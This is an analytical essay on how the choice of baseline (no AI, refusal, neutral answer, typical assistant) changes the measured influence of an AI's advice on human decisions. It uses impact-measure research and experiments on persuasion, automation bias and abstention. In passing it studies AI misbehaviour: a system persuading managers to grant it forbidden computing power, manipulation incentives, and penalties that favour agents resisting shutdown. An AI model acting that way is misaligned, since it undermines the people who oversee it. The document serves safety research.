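# Choosing a no-influence baseline for an AI's effect on human decisions

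## Why an AI's effect on people needs a comparison

In research on how artificial intelligence affects people, a baseline is the situation that researchers compare with what an AI system did. People ask AI assistants about money, health, elections and work before making decisions. Whether an assistant changed a decision depends on what the person would have done otherwise. "Otherwise" can mean having no assistant, getting a refusal from the assistant, using a different assistant, or talking with a colleague. A no-influence baseline would not push the person in any direction. None of the usual candidates fully meets this standard, because a refusal, a silence or a carefully balanced answer can also change a decision.

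### A rule against acting through others

The difficulty appears as soon as someone writes a rule for an AI system that talks to people, such as "do not gain more computing power, yourself or through others." Developers have reason to want this rule, since a system with more computing power can do more, including things nobody approved. "Yourself" covers direct acts, such as starting extra servers, and "through others" covers indirect ones. Stuart Armstrong, in *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*, describes a limit on an agent's own power that leaves it free to build a second agent, which can then grow very powerful without triggering the limit. An AI system can also get around such a limit by acting through a person instead of a second agent.

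Suppose a company's managers ask an AI system whether to give it more computing access. The system can only write a reply, and the managers make the decision.

If no manager's decision ever counts as the system's doing, the words "through others" have no effect, and the system may persuade managers to give it what the rule forbids it to take directly. If every decision counts, the system breaks the rule even when a manager budgeted for the extra capacity months ago and signs the form without reading the reply. The system could then follow the rule only by stopping managers from approving anything.

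Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, ran into the same difficulty with penalties for an agent's side effects. In *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures*, he imagines an agent that pushes a vase to the left, after which a person decides to break it. Penalizing the agent for the breakage gives it a reason to keep people from acting freely, which is the clinginess of the title, but if the agent isn't penalized, it can have people do damage for it. A commenter on the post doubted that the penalty would make the agent clingy, because holding people in stasis is itself a large effect. The commenter suggested that a penalty covering human reactions might instead teach the agent to avoid undue influence, but agreed that an agent without one could use people to do damage, and called this a manipulation incentive.

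So the rule has to count some human decisions and leave out others, and the natural test is whether the person would have made the same decision anyway. The manager with the budget would have signed without the reply, but a manager who meant to refuse until she read it would not have. Both claims are counterfactuals, meaning claims about what would have happened if one thing had been different.

### What nobody can observe

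When a manager reads an AI's reply before making a decision, no one can observe what she would have decided at that moment without it. Asking her again the next day does not solve this, because she will remember the reply. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, which is that only one of the two possible outcomes occurs for a given person at a given moment.

Influence is easier to measure in software than in people. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) measures how a piece of outside text influences a language model, the kind of program behind AI assistants. The researchers record the model's answer with all the supplied text in place, then remove one piece, hold everything else fixed, and draw four new answers. Text that only reinforces an answer the model would give anyway does not count as influential. The method works because the researchers can run the model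 again as if it had never seen the missing piece, whereas a manager who has seen an AI's advice can't make the decision again as if she hadn't.

With people, researchers fall back on groups. They assign some participants at random to see the AI's actual output and others to a baseline, then compare how the two groups decide. The effect of the output on approvals is

effect = (share who approve after the actual output) − (share who approve under the baseline).

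This is an average, and it can mislead. If a reply turned as many managers against approval as toward it, the measured effect would be zero even though the reply had changed many minds. The average also doesn't show which managers the reply swayed. If a rule depends on whether the system caused a particular approval, such an experiment can provide at best a probability.

The researcher must also decide what to count. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) describes an experiment in which, in one condition, an AI replaced a cancellation letter with one that only suspended the arrangement. Of the 60 people in that condition, 52 (86.7%) sent a letter, against 88.3% of people whose AI had complied, so on a count of letters sent the AI had practically no effect. But only seven of the 60 sent a cancellation, so 11.7% carried out the decision faithfully, against 88.3% in the comparison group. (The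 researchers asked about final intentions only after the letters were sent, so the data don't show what people understood as they sent them.) The comparison group also had an AI, so the figures compare a substituting AI with a compliant one and don't show how either compares with no AI.

Experiments like this test particular outputs. Developers usually care about something larger, the system's policy, which is the full rule by which it chooses what to output, whatever the question and whoever asks. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a definition of influence for whole policies. To say that a system influenced someone, they write, one must answer the question "relative to what?" Their answer is an inaction policy, under which the AI always does nothing. They then follow the person's "cognitive state" θ (preferences,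 beliefs, emotions) from step to step, and say that a policy π influences the person when

P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_H₋₁ | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_H₋₁ | inaction).

An AI influences a person if the person's states over H steps follow a different probability distribution under the AI's policy than they would if the AI did nothing. Any difference counts, even a small or welcome one, so a tutor that teaches a pupil fractions influences the pupil.

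In the same framework, a training objective creates an incentive for influence when every policy that scores best under it influences the person. The system doesn't need to intend this. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, whom a recommender system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates the first push at −100, but once converted he rates each later push at +100. If the objective adds up Bob's ratings at the time he gives them, then over three or more steps the best-scoring policy is to convert him and keep pushing.

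### The candidates

For the managers, a no-output baseline means that the AI gave them nothing. The company may never have deployed it, the managers may not have consulted it, or it may have stayed silent or refused, and these are different situations. A neutral-answer baseline is a reply meant to favour neither approval nor rejection. A typical-system baseline is what they would have heard from an ordinary assistant, the head of IT, or whoever else they would normally have asked. A starting-state baseline is the view they held before they consulted the AI.

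Each possible baseline can influence people in its own way. A refusal, for example, may itself tell people something. Even an AI that offers no advice can affect a decision, as Naito and Shirado (2026) argue in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*. They told participants that an AI had predicted which of two options they would choose, and that one box held either three dollars or nothing depending on the prediction. They deliberately gave no information about how reliable the AI was. They argue that when people think an AI can foresee their behaviour, the prediction alone may shape their choice. Carroll and colleagues concede that an inaction policy is hard to define in practice, and they call for extra caution about influence where this difficulty is severe.

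An AI's effect depends on what the AI is compared with, because there is no natural zero point to measure from. Tappin (2026), in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, gives the example of a drug that can look beneficial against a placebo but useless or harmful against the existing treatment. He adds that no counterfactual is intrinsically more correct than another, since each serves a different goal.

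### Three uses for a baseline

If the goal is to measure what chatbots do to individuals and society, Tappin thinks the right comparison is what people would otherwise have been doing. Finding that out takes surveys, diaries and usage data, and the answer changes as more people use chatbots. For example, a friend you would once have called may now be busy talking to a chatbot.

Another goal is to limit the system, in training or by rule. An influence penalty does this by subtracting a cost from the system's score:

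score = task reward − λ × (distance from the baseline),

where λ sets how heavily departures weigh. Here the baseline no longer just describes behaviour. It shapes it, so a quirk that would be harmless in a measurement becomes something the system learns. Victoria Krakovna, who posts on the forum LessWrong as Vika, discusses such a case in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020). A robot earns a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. Had the robot done nothing from the start, the vase would have broken. For a researcher that is an excellent comparison, because it credits the robot with one saved vase. As a penalty it is perverse. Once the robot has collected its reward, it can lower the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt, since a broken vase is what the baseline contains. Cancelling one's own effects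 in this way is called offsetting.

If the system must follow a rule during a conversation, it has to estimate the baseline while it writes. A survey of whom managers would otherwise have asked may work well for a researcher but come too late for the system to use in its reply.

The last use of a comparison is to assign responsibility for something that has already happened. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) gives a common definition of harm, in which an AI's decision harms a person if and only if she would have been better off had the AI not taken it. The size of the harm is the expected gain in her welfare had the AI taken a default decision instead. The result therefore depends on the default. A mediocre answer may not harm a reader compared with silence, but may harm her compared with a competent answer. The European Union's ban on manipulative AI depends on whether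 people took decisions they would not otherwise have taken, but Tappin could not find a definition of "otherwise" in the law or its guidelines.

Counterfactual tests also give odd results when several causes are each necessary. Suppose approval for the extra computing access required both a favourable reply from the AI and the finance director's signature. If either had been missing, the approval would have failed, so the test attributes all of it to the AI and all of it to the director. That is acceptable in an experiment but not when dividing up blame.

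An action can be attributed to an AI without estimating what the person would have done otherwise. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, attributes a user's regretted action to the AI only when there is explicit evidence that the user acted because of something the AI said or did. The study would count a user who reports that they sent an email the AI wrote and that it backfired, but not one who mentions a terrible decision last week without referring to the AI. It also excludes anyone who acted before the conversation. Because the rule relies only on the transcript, it will miss people who never noticed the influence or never came back to mention it, and it will include people who would have sent much the same email unaided. The rule is therefore a cautious standard for attributing a particular action to an AI, but a poor way to estimate how much AIs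 change what people do.

### What happens by default, and what ought to happen

In a comment on Vika's post, adamShimi asked whether "what would have happened otherwise" should be a question of fact, as it sounds.

In one of the post's cases, an agent has to drive along a straight road. Once it has accelerated, doing nothing keeps the car rolling at constant speed, through a red light and into a pedestrian. A single-step baseline is what would happen if the agent did nothing from the current moment on. By the time the light is in view, that baseline includes the collision, so the agent gets no further penalty for running the light and would probably get one for braking. This case led adamShimi to observe that the baseline is sometimes what should happen and sometimes what should not, and to ask why the measure did not first evaluate the baseline and penalise departures only from a good one.

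Vika answered that a baseline is meant to show what happens by default, not what should happen. It filters out effects the agent did not cause. Otherwise the agent would be penalized for other people's actions and have a reason to interfere with them. Saying what should happen usually takes human input specific to each environment, which researchers working on such penalties generally try to avoid. adamShimi objected that killing someone by doing nothing feels different from not killing someone by doing nothing. Vika replied that these measures do not make such judgements. She said doing nothing is like never having been deployed, and an undeployed agent is not responsible if someone dies. She suspected that the intuition came from the word "killing".

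Turner, commenting as TurnTrout, asked how anyone would know what should happen. adamShimi suggested comparing both options with the present state of the world, in which the pedestrian is alive. Turner liked the idea but objected that the agent is running at present, so letting people switch it off would count as a huge departure. The penalty would therefore favour agents that avoid shutdown.

Vika's answer correctly explains that the filter is meant to separate effects the agent caused from effects it did not. But it relies on the word "default", which is clear enough for a rolling car and much less clear for a system whose job is to answer questions. When managers put a question to an assistant that answers nearly everything, the default is a reply, and silence is a departure from it. Another possible default is never having deployed the system. In the discussion of Turner's post on clinginess,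 one participant noted that if an agent did nothing, people would conclude that the design had failed and try another. So the world without this AI probably has a different AI in it. Choosing among these defaults requires a view of which comparison is fair, and that view is already partly about what ought to happen.

Even if the default were settled, comparing an AI's effects with it would not show which ones are objectionable. Managers who reject the request because the reply accurately describes its costs depart from the baseline, as do managers who approve it because the reply describes them falsely. Vika relies partly on the task reward to separate acceptable effects from unacceptable ones. If the robot earns its reward in every state where the vase is whole, it no longer has a reason to put the vase back. For advice, no one has a reward that specifies which ways of changing a person's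 mind are proper. Turner looked for a value-free way to distinguish an agent that forces a person at gunpoint to break a vase from one that merely acts, after which the person decides to break it. He became more pessimistic that a concise solution exists.

In the 2020 thread, he suggested training a "dumber" policy and using its behaviour as the reference, which would help to encode what should normally happen. The idea is sensible, but it completely mixes the two questions, because somebody has to decide how dumb the policy should be and what to train it on. A developer who compares the managers' AI with a weaker adviser that has no stake in the outcome has chosen a standard of good advice and used it as the default.

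## How the measured effect changes with the baseline

The choice of baseline can change both the size and the direction of a measured effect. Suppose the managers from the previous section rule on many requests for more computing access. They approve 30% of the requests when they have no AI system to consult, 40% when they ask the AI and it refuses to answer, 50% after a neutral list of reasons for and against, and 60% after a reply from a typical assistant. After the reply from the AI under test, they approve 58%.

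The effect of an answer *a* is p(a) − b, where p(a) is the share who approve after reading *a* and b is the share who approve under the baseline. For the reply under test, p(a) is always 0.58, and only b changes.

Percentage points treat a rise from 1% to 3% like a rise from 58% to 60%, although the first triples the number of approvals. Log-odds correct for this. The odds of approval are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so that

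effect in log-odds = ln[p/(1 − p)] − ln[b/(1 − b)].

On this scale the rise from 1% to 3% is worth 1.12 and the rise from 58% to 60% only 0.08.

| Baseline | Approval under the baseline | Effect of the tested reply, in points | Effect in log-odds | Approval shares within 0.5 log-odds of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system | 30% | +28 | 1.17 | 21–41% |
| The AI refuses | 40% | +18 | 0.73 | 29–52% |
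| Neutral list | 50% | +8 | 0.32 | 38–62% |
| Typical assistant | 60% | −2 | −0.08 | 48–71% |

The reply and the managers are the same in every row. The reply more than triples the odds of approval compared with no system, but slightly lowers them compared with a typical assistant.

Suppose a developer forbids any answer that moves the decision by more than 0.5 in log-odds. One proposed guardrail uses log-odds in this way, with abstention as the baseline. The developer's limit blocks the tested reply under the first two baselines and allows it under the other two. It also blocks the neutral list if the baseline is no system, since the list raises approval from 30% to 50%, a change of 0.85 in log-odds. As the last column shows, no answer can meet the limit against both no system and a typical assistant, because the first requires approval of 41% or less and the second requires 48% or more.

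The size of an effect also depends on the scale used to measure it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports effects as differences in percentage points, including one of more than 10 points on signing a real petition. A 10-point rise is 0.40 in log-odds if signing goes from 45% to 55%, but 1.21 if it goes from 5% to 15%, so only the first would fall within a limit of 0.5. In the same studies, effects on attitudes did not correlate with effects on behaviour, so a limit on how far an AI may shift opinions could miss its effect on actions.

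### When the baseline becomes a target

A developer who trains a system, or lets it choose among drafts, needs to compare answers with one another. The form of the penalty determines whether the baseline affects that comparison.

Take the influence penalty from the previous section and use the plain difference as the distance. With r(a) as the task reward,

score(a) = r(a) − λ[p(a) − b] = r(a) − λp(a) + λb.

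The last term is the same for every answer. Moving the baseline from 30% to 60% adds 0.3λ to every score, so the ranking of the answers doesn't change. The ranking also stays the same in log-odds, and when scores are averaged over many questions, because each question's baseline adds its own constant. This no longer holds if the system's own behaviour can alter the baseline, as it can with a single-step baseline.

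The baseline doesn't affect the ranking because this formula in effect penalizes approvals themselves. Of two equally useful answers, the one that leaves fewer managers approving always scores higher, even when approval is already far below the baseline. That might suit a rule against gaining computing power, but if the decision were whether to get vaccinated, the same formula would reward an AI for talking people out of it.

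A developer who wants to discourage influence in both directions would use the absolute difference:

score(a) = r(a) − λ|p(a) − b|.

This penalty is zero only when p(a) = b, and it grows as p(a) moves away from b in either direction. Among equally useful answers, the one that keeps approval at b therefore scores best. A more useful answer that moves approval away from b by δ scores higher only if it gains more than λδ in task reward. If λ is so large that no answer gains that much, the best-scoring answer leaves approval exactly at b.

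Suppose the AI has three drafts and λ = 1. The task rewards are invented. The last four columns give each draft's score under the absolute penalty.

| Draft | Task reward | Approval | No system (30%) | Refusal (40%) | Neutral list (50%) | Typical assistant (60%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stresses the costs | 0.70 | 30% | **0.70** | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Gives both sides | 0.80 | 50% | 0.60 | **0.70** | **0.80** | 0.70 |
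| Reply under test | 0.85 | 58% | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.77 | **0.83** |

With the plain difference, the draft that stresses the costs ranks first under all four baselines. With the absolute difference, the top draft changes with the baseline and tends to be the one whose approval share is closest to it, so whoever sets the baseline in effect chooses how many managers should approve.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulated conveyor belt that carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent has to get to a certain square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it touches the dish. Without a penalty, the agent leaves the dish on the belt. With a penalty for departing from the starting state, it moves the dish off the belt, because nobody had eaten the sushi at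 the start. An adviser penalized for any distance from the managers' original views could similarly steer them back to those views, even if a colleague had given them a good argument for changing their minds.

Carroll and colleagues examined the extreme case, in which the AI may use only policies that do not influence the person at all. They kept the objective that made converting Bob worthwhile. In most of their examples, doing nothing was then the only optimal policy.

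An absolute penalty also penalizes good departures from the baseline as much as bad ones. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each unit of waste, compared with a plant that does not operate. The AI has reason to choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces more waste that is harmless. Adjusting λ does not help, since a heavy penalty leads the AI to shut the plant and a light one risks the release of toxic waste. The penalty would also discourage the AI from capturing carbon dioxide, even if it could do so at no cost. In the managers' case, an answer that corrects a false belief is penalized as much as one that plants a false belief, if both change approval by the same amount.

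A developer also cannot rely on trial and error to find a good λ. Lindner and colleagues point out that people often start with a high value and lower it until the system does something useful. If they lower it in fixed steps, they can go directly from a λ at which the system does nothing to one at which it behaves unsafely.

### Measures that count only one direction

A penalty can also ignore departures on one side of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues treat the baseline and the way of measuring distance from it as separate design choices. One of their measures compares the states the agent can still reach with those it could have reached under the baseline. Its standard form uses a "truncated" difference, which counts lost options and ignores gained ones, while the alternative, an absolute difference, counts both. This choice is decisive for a rule against gaining computing power, because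 the truncated difference does not penalize the agent for extra power.

A one-sided penalty on the managers' approvals would be λ × max{0, p(a) − b}, which applies only when approval exceeds the baseline. With a typical assistant as the baseline, the tested reply would incur no penalty, and neither would a reply that cut approval from 60% to 10%. A developer who worries only about AI systems gaining power may accept that, but a company that needs the extra capacity may not.

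Measures of harm have the same one-sided form. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* turns its definition of harm into a formula, the "counterfactual harm gap" of a decision d₁ relative to a default decision d₀:

Ω(d₁, d₀) = E[max{0, Y(d₀) − Y(d₁)}].

Y is 1 if things turn out well for the person and 0 if they do not. Ω is the expected harm from the AI's decision, calculated under the AI's own model of the world. The term inside the brackets is 1 for someone who would have done well under the default but does badly under the AI's decision. It is 0 for everyone else, including people the decision rescued from a bad outcome, so rescuing one person does not offset harming another.

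*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) shows that two treatments with the same average effect can do different amounts of harm. In its example, half of all patients with a certain disease die if nobody treats them. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive, so the average effect compared with no treatment is 30 percentage points. But half of the patients killed by the second treatment would have lived without it, so its expected harm is 0.1, while the first treatment's is zero. The average effect equals expected benefit minus expected harm, so two options with the same average effect can differ greatly in both.

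Richens and colleagues then subtract λ times the harm from a person's utility, which makes a harm weigh 1 + λ times as much as an equal benefit. They tested this on a model of how patients respond to the drug aripiprazole, fitted to data from randomized trials. A lower dose than the one with the greatest average effect reduced harm by 90% and the average effect by only 2%.

Another of their examples shows why a penalty needs a baseline. Alice has invested $80 and can expect an average return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment, make a clever trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and give her back the $80. An assistant that penalizes variance never makes the $10 trade. Instead, it shrinks or cancels the investment, depending on how heavy the penalty is, because it treats market swings that would have happened anyway as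 its own effect. An assistant that penalizes harm relative to leaving the investment alone never lowers Alice's expected return.

That result depends on the default too. If the default were to cancel the investment, then leaving it alone would count as harmful whenever the return fell below $80, which would happen about 42% of the time. Richens and colleagues, like Tappin, choose the default based on the purpose of the analysis. For a negligent medical decision, they would use standard clinical practice.

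Because it ignores improvements, the measure is easy to pass when the default is low. Suppose managers make the right decision 50% of the time with no system, 70% after the tested reply, and 80% with a competent adviser. Compared with no system, the reply may have harmed nobody, in which case a perfect reply would score the same. Compared with the competent adviser, the tested reply must have harmed at least 10% of the managers.

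Some philosophers would object that the AI did not harm those 10% but only failed to help them as much as it could have. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) argues that failing to make someone better off is not enough for harm, although the simple counterfactual test treats it as harm. Its definition adds a default level of welfare, and an act that leaves a person at or above that level does not harm them. The paper shows that the same case can count as harm or not depending on the level, and accepts that reasonable people can disagree about the right one, as they do about euthanasia. The definition therefore makes the choice of baseline explicit but does not settle it. Richens and colleagues object that the definition is workable only in simple models with few variables.

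### Decisions that an average hides

Because the effect is an average, 28 points need not mean that 28% of managers decided differently. Let T be the share of managers whom the reply turned toward approval, and A the share whom it turned away. The experiment measures only the difference, T − A = 0.28.

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, worked out the tightest limits that such an experiment can place on a share like A. With no further information about the people involved, they are

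max{0, b − p} ≤ A ≤ min{b, 1 − p}.

A manager who was turned away must be among both the 30% who would have approved with no system and the 42% who reject after the reply, so A can be anything from 0 to 30%. The share who decided differently is T + A = 0.28 + 2A, which lies between 28% and 88%. At the upper end, out of every 100 managers, the reply changed the decisions of all 30 who would have approved unaided and 58 of the 70 who would have rejected.

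| Baseline | Average effect, in points | Share who may have decided differently |
|---|---|---|
| No system | +28 | 28–88% |
| The AI refuses | +18 | 18–98% |
| Neutral list | +8 | 8–92% |
| Typical assistant | −2 | 2–82% |

The upper ends of the ranges are implausible for ordinary advice, but the approval shares alone cannot rule them out. Kallus proves that, outside special cases, even an experiment with unlimited data would leave a range.

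Knowing more about the managers narrows the range. Suppose half of them have spare budget, and their approvals rise from 50% with no system to 90% after the reply, while approvals among the other half rise from 10% to 26%. The overall shares are still 30% and 58%. But the reply can have turned at most 10% of each half from approving to rejecting, because only 10% of the first half rejected after the reply and only 10% of the second half would have approved without the system. The share of all managers who decided differently is therefore between 28% and 48%.

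Economists who study persuasion often ask a narrower question, namely how many of the people who were not already convinced a message won over. Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, call this the persuasion rate. If the message pushes nobody the other way, it equals

(p − b) / (1 − b).

The measured effect of the tested reply is 40% against no system, 30% against a refusal and 16% against the neutral list. The formula gives −5% against a typical assistant, but a share cannot be negative. The formula assumes that the reply turns no managers away, and this assumption fails here because approval is lower with the tested reply (58%) than with the typical assistant (60%).

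The baseline appears twice in this formula, so changing it can reorder systems even though the formula has no absolute value. A gain of 10 points counts as 14% where the baseline is 30%, but as 50% where the baseline is 80%. If a developer averages persuasion rates over several questions, a new baseline changes the weight of each question and can therefore change which system scores as more persuasive.

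The formula also needs the share who would approve with no exposure, which a control group may not provide. Jun and Lee discuss a study that estimated how Fox News affected votes for Republican presidential candidates by comparing places with and without the channel on local cable. The study used the vote share in places without the channel to approximate the unobserved share among unexposed people. Jun and Lee show that this approximation can produce a persuasion rate above 100%. The same problem arises if some managers in a control group use the AI after being asked not to.

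For a rule against gaining computing power through others, it is useful to know what share of the managers who approved after reading the reply did so because of it. *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (2024) estimates this by dividing the same difference, p − b, by p, the share who took the action after exposure. If messages can also backfire, and the average effect is not negative, the result is a lower bound. For the tested reply, at least 48% of the approvals would not have happened with no system, at least 31% after a refusal, and at least 14% after the neutral list. With a typical assistant as the baseline, the lower bound is zero, so all the managers who approved might have done so anyway.

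## No output as the baseline

No output is the most intuitive candidate for a baseline, since an AI that gives no answer seems to leave people where they were, but it covers four different situations for the managers who decide on computing access. Their company may never have had an AI. It may have one that they don't consult. It may have one that reads every request, comments only when it finds a problem, and stays silent on this request. Or the managers may ask the AI for advice and get a refusal.

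Vika treated two of these as equivalent when she said that doing nothing is like never having been deployed. That is roughly right for a robot beside a conveyor belt, because a vase falls the same way whether the robot is idle or was never installed. But managers know that the AI is there. They can rely on it, guess what it would have answered and draw conclusions from its silence, so the four versions can lead to four different decisions.

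### An AI that nobody consults

Some of the earlier evidence that an AI's mere existence matters comes from placebo research. Aalto University's *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance* describes an experiment in which people paired letters that appeared on a screen at varying speeds, once on their own and once with what they believed was an AI's help. The researchers told half of them that the system was reliable and would improve their performance, and the other half that it was unreliable and would worsen it. No AI was involved, but both groups worked faster and more attentively when they thought one was. An online replication gave similar results.

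Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, concluded that many studies may have been skewed in favour of AI systems. When a study compares people who have an AI with people who know they have none, the measured effect includes the effect of their expectations. Giving the comparison group a sham AI separates the AI's own effect from that of expectations, as a sugar pill does for a drug, but the baseline is then a world in which people believe they have an AI rather than a world without one.

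Naito and Shirado's experiments, in which people believed that an AI had predicted their choice, removed the AI's output altogether. Participants could take only Box B, which held either three dollars or nothing, or take both Box B and Box A, which always held one dollar. The contents were already fixed, so taking both always paid a dollar more. The researchers told one group that the AI had put money in Box B only if it expected the person to leave Box A behind. For the control group, the payoffs were the same, but a random device decided whether Box B held money.

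In the first study of 200 people, 41% of the AI group gave up the certain dollar, against 26% of the control group. In the second study of 601 people, 45% of those who only read about the AI gave it up, as did 42% of those who first chatted with it, against 15.3% in both control groups. Pooled over the two studies, the odds of giving up the dollar were 3.39 times as high with the AI (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). That is 1.22 in log-odds, more than double the limit of 0.5 that blocked the tested reply to the managers. Yet the AI had not recommended anything or revealed its prediction, and no real prediction took place.

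Naito and Shirado think that people who believe an AI can foresee their behaviour treat their own choice as a sign of what is in the box. Participants in the AI groups rated its accuracy at about 62% on average. That is above chance, but by this reasoning the AI must be right more than two-thirds of the time for taking only Box B to pay more on average. People who took one box and people who took both also held similar beliefs about its accuracy. Belief in the AI's foresight is therefore only part of the explanation, as the researchers say.

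A third study put 303 people into three imagined situations, such as deciding whether to attend a job interview after another company had already predicted whether they would. People chose the option that corresponds to taking one box in 10.6% of cases when nobody had made a prediction, 26.7% when an AI had, and 36.6% when a human expert had. The AI's prediction therefore raised the share by 16 points compared with no prediction and lowered it by 10 compared with an expert's. (The no-prediction versions were not perfect controls. In a situation about a mobile phone plan, the control text also left out the rule that favoured customers who use little data.)

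The effect also persisted after people saw evidence against the AI. In the fourth study, 201 people played five rounds and learned after each one whether the AI had been right. For about half of them, the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes. The share of this group who took only Box B fell to 30.6% in the last round, still twice the share in the second study's control groups. For the others, the AI always predicted that they would take only Box B, and the share who did so held steady.

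These participants believed that an AI had made a prediction about them personally and that their pay depended on it. An unused program on a manager's computer has no such role. The experiments show that a belief about an AI can change a choice without any output from the AI, but they do not show that every idle assistant has this effect.

In a more ordinary case, people can choose whether to consult an assistant. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and always let them answer "I don't know". They chose questions that their AI almost always got wrong. In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without the AI and 6% of the time when they could ask it. In a later experiment without payment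 for accuracy, access to the AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from about 30 to 76 out of 100.

The researchers attribute the change to access alone. But where they counted requests, people consulted the AI on about five of the six questions, so the results mostly reflect the answers people read. They are weak evidence about someone who has an AI but doesn't use it. They do show how much the choice between "no AI exists" and "an AI is available" matters. Managers with no AI might send a third of the difficult requests back for more information, while managers who can consult one might rule on nearly all of them.

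A company also cannot learn the effect of not consulting an AI by comparing managers who asked it with managers who did not. A manager with spare budget may approve a request without asking the AI, which makes not asking look like a cause of approval. To avoid this, the company would have to assign access at random, but it would then be measuring the effect of access on everyone, including managers who never use the AI.

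### What people learn from silence

Suppose that 20% of the plans submitted to the managers are faulty, and that an AI checker flags 90% of the faulty plans and 10% of the sound ones. Of every 100 plans, 20 are faulty and the checker misses two of them. Of the 80 sound plans, it leaves 72 alone. So after silence, the chance that a plan is faulty is

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.72) = 2.7%.

Without a checker, a well-informed manager would put the chance of a fault at 20%, and after a flag, at 69%. With these error rates, a flag raises the log-odds by 2.20 and silence lowers them by the same amount. Silence must lower the manager's estimate if a flag raises it, because the average over flagged and unflagged plans has to be 20%.

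The effect on decisions can be larger still. If the managers approve only plans with less than a 5% chance of a fault, they approve none without the checker. With it, they approve the 74% of plans for which it produces no output, so all these approvals depend on having the checker.

What managers can learn from silence depends on how the checker works. If it never flags anything, its silence gives them no information. If it fails to run on half of all plans and managers cannot tell when, the chance of a fault after silence is 12.6%. If managers think it catches 90% of faulty plans but it catches only half, they treat a 12% risk as a 2.7% risk.

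*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which 120 medical students prescribed medicines for imaginary patients. Every case contained one error, such as a dangerous combination of drugs. With no alert system, the students missed the error in 49.1% of cases. With a system that warned them about it, they missed it in 8.3%. With a system that stayed silent about it, they missed it in 77.8%, although the researchers had told them that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the drug reference. The system that missed the error also raised a false alarm about a safe medicine in the same case, so distraction may account for some of the gap. Students missed 29 percentage points more errors with this system than with no system, but a rule that treated its silence as no output would count its effect as zero.

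The checker has no interest in the outcome. Two 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, gave the classic account of what people should conclude when someone with an interest stays silent. Imagine ten sellers whose goods are worth $1, $2 and so on up to $10. Each seller can prove what the goods are worth or keep quiet, but cannot lie. If all of them kept quiet, buyers would pay the average, $5.50, so the sellers with goods worth $6 or more would do better to speak. Buyers would then know that the remaining sellers' goods are worth $3 on average, so the sellers at $4 and $5 would speak too. The seller at $3 would speak next, and then the one at $2. This process, which economists call unravelling, ends when only the $1 seller is silent and buyers can infer what that seller's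 goods are worth.

If an AI would benefit from the extra computing access and can withhold facts but not invent them, managers who understand this should take its silence about running costs as a sign that the costs are high. This inference depends on strong conditions, because the managers must know that the AI has the figures, would benefit from approval and was free to share them. If a company rule stops the AI from discussing any budget, managers can't infer anything about this one from its refusal.

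This suggests that an abstention would be less informative if it depended on the question and not on what the answer would have been. Many proposed systems instead withhold advice when they are unsure or expect the advice to do damage, so each abstention tells people something about the case in front of them.

### How people respond to a refusal

Researchers who design AI systems that can abstain often test them by simulation. They record how people decide on their own and assume that people will decide the same way when the AI abstains. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on 259 clinicians, using cases of patients with sudden respiratory failure. These patients can have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of the three, and each condition has its own treatment.

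Each clinician first treated three patients without AI. For the next six patients, an AI scored how likely each condition was. For one group of clinicians, the system replaced the AI's wrong scores, and a few right ones, with a message that the model "defers to you". Those clinicians also had to confirm they understood that the AI was expressing no view on the condition. The results below cover the conditions for which the AI's score was wrong or withheld.

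| | No AI | AI defers | AI shows its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 42% | 41% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 41% | 55% |

Deferring prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. The wrong scores therefore caused no additional missed treatments if the baseline is the deferral, but ten points more if the baseline is no AI. The clinicians always saw the cases without AI first, so tiredness may explain part of the difference. In an exploratory comparison, missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had not used such tools before and by 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to test that difference.

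Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken "defers to you" to mean that the AI had found nothing. Or the conditions that still had scores may have come to mind more easily and crowded out the others. In either case, the clinicians were responding to a missing score, and clinicians working without an AI do not see a score as missing.

A refusal can also change how people receive the AI's later answers. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), people made eight personal finance decisions. One group had an AI that advised every time. The other group learned that the AI would advise only when it judged its input beneficial, and for two of the early decisions, chosen at random, it displayed only "No advice available." On the last two decisions, both groups received advice on the same terms.

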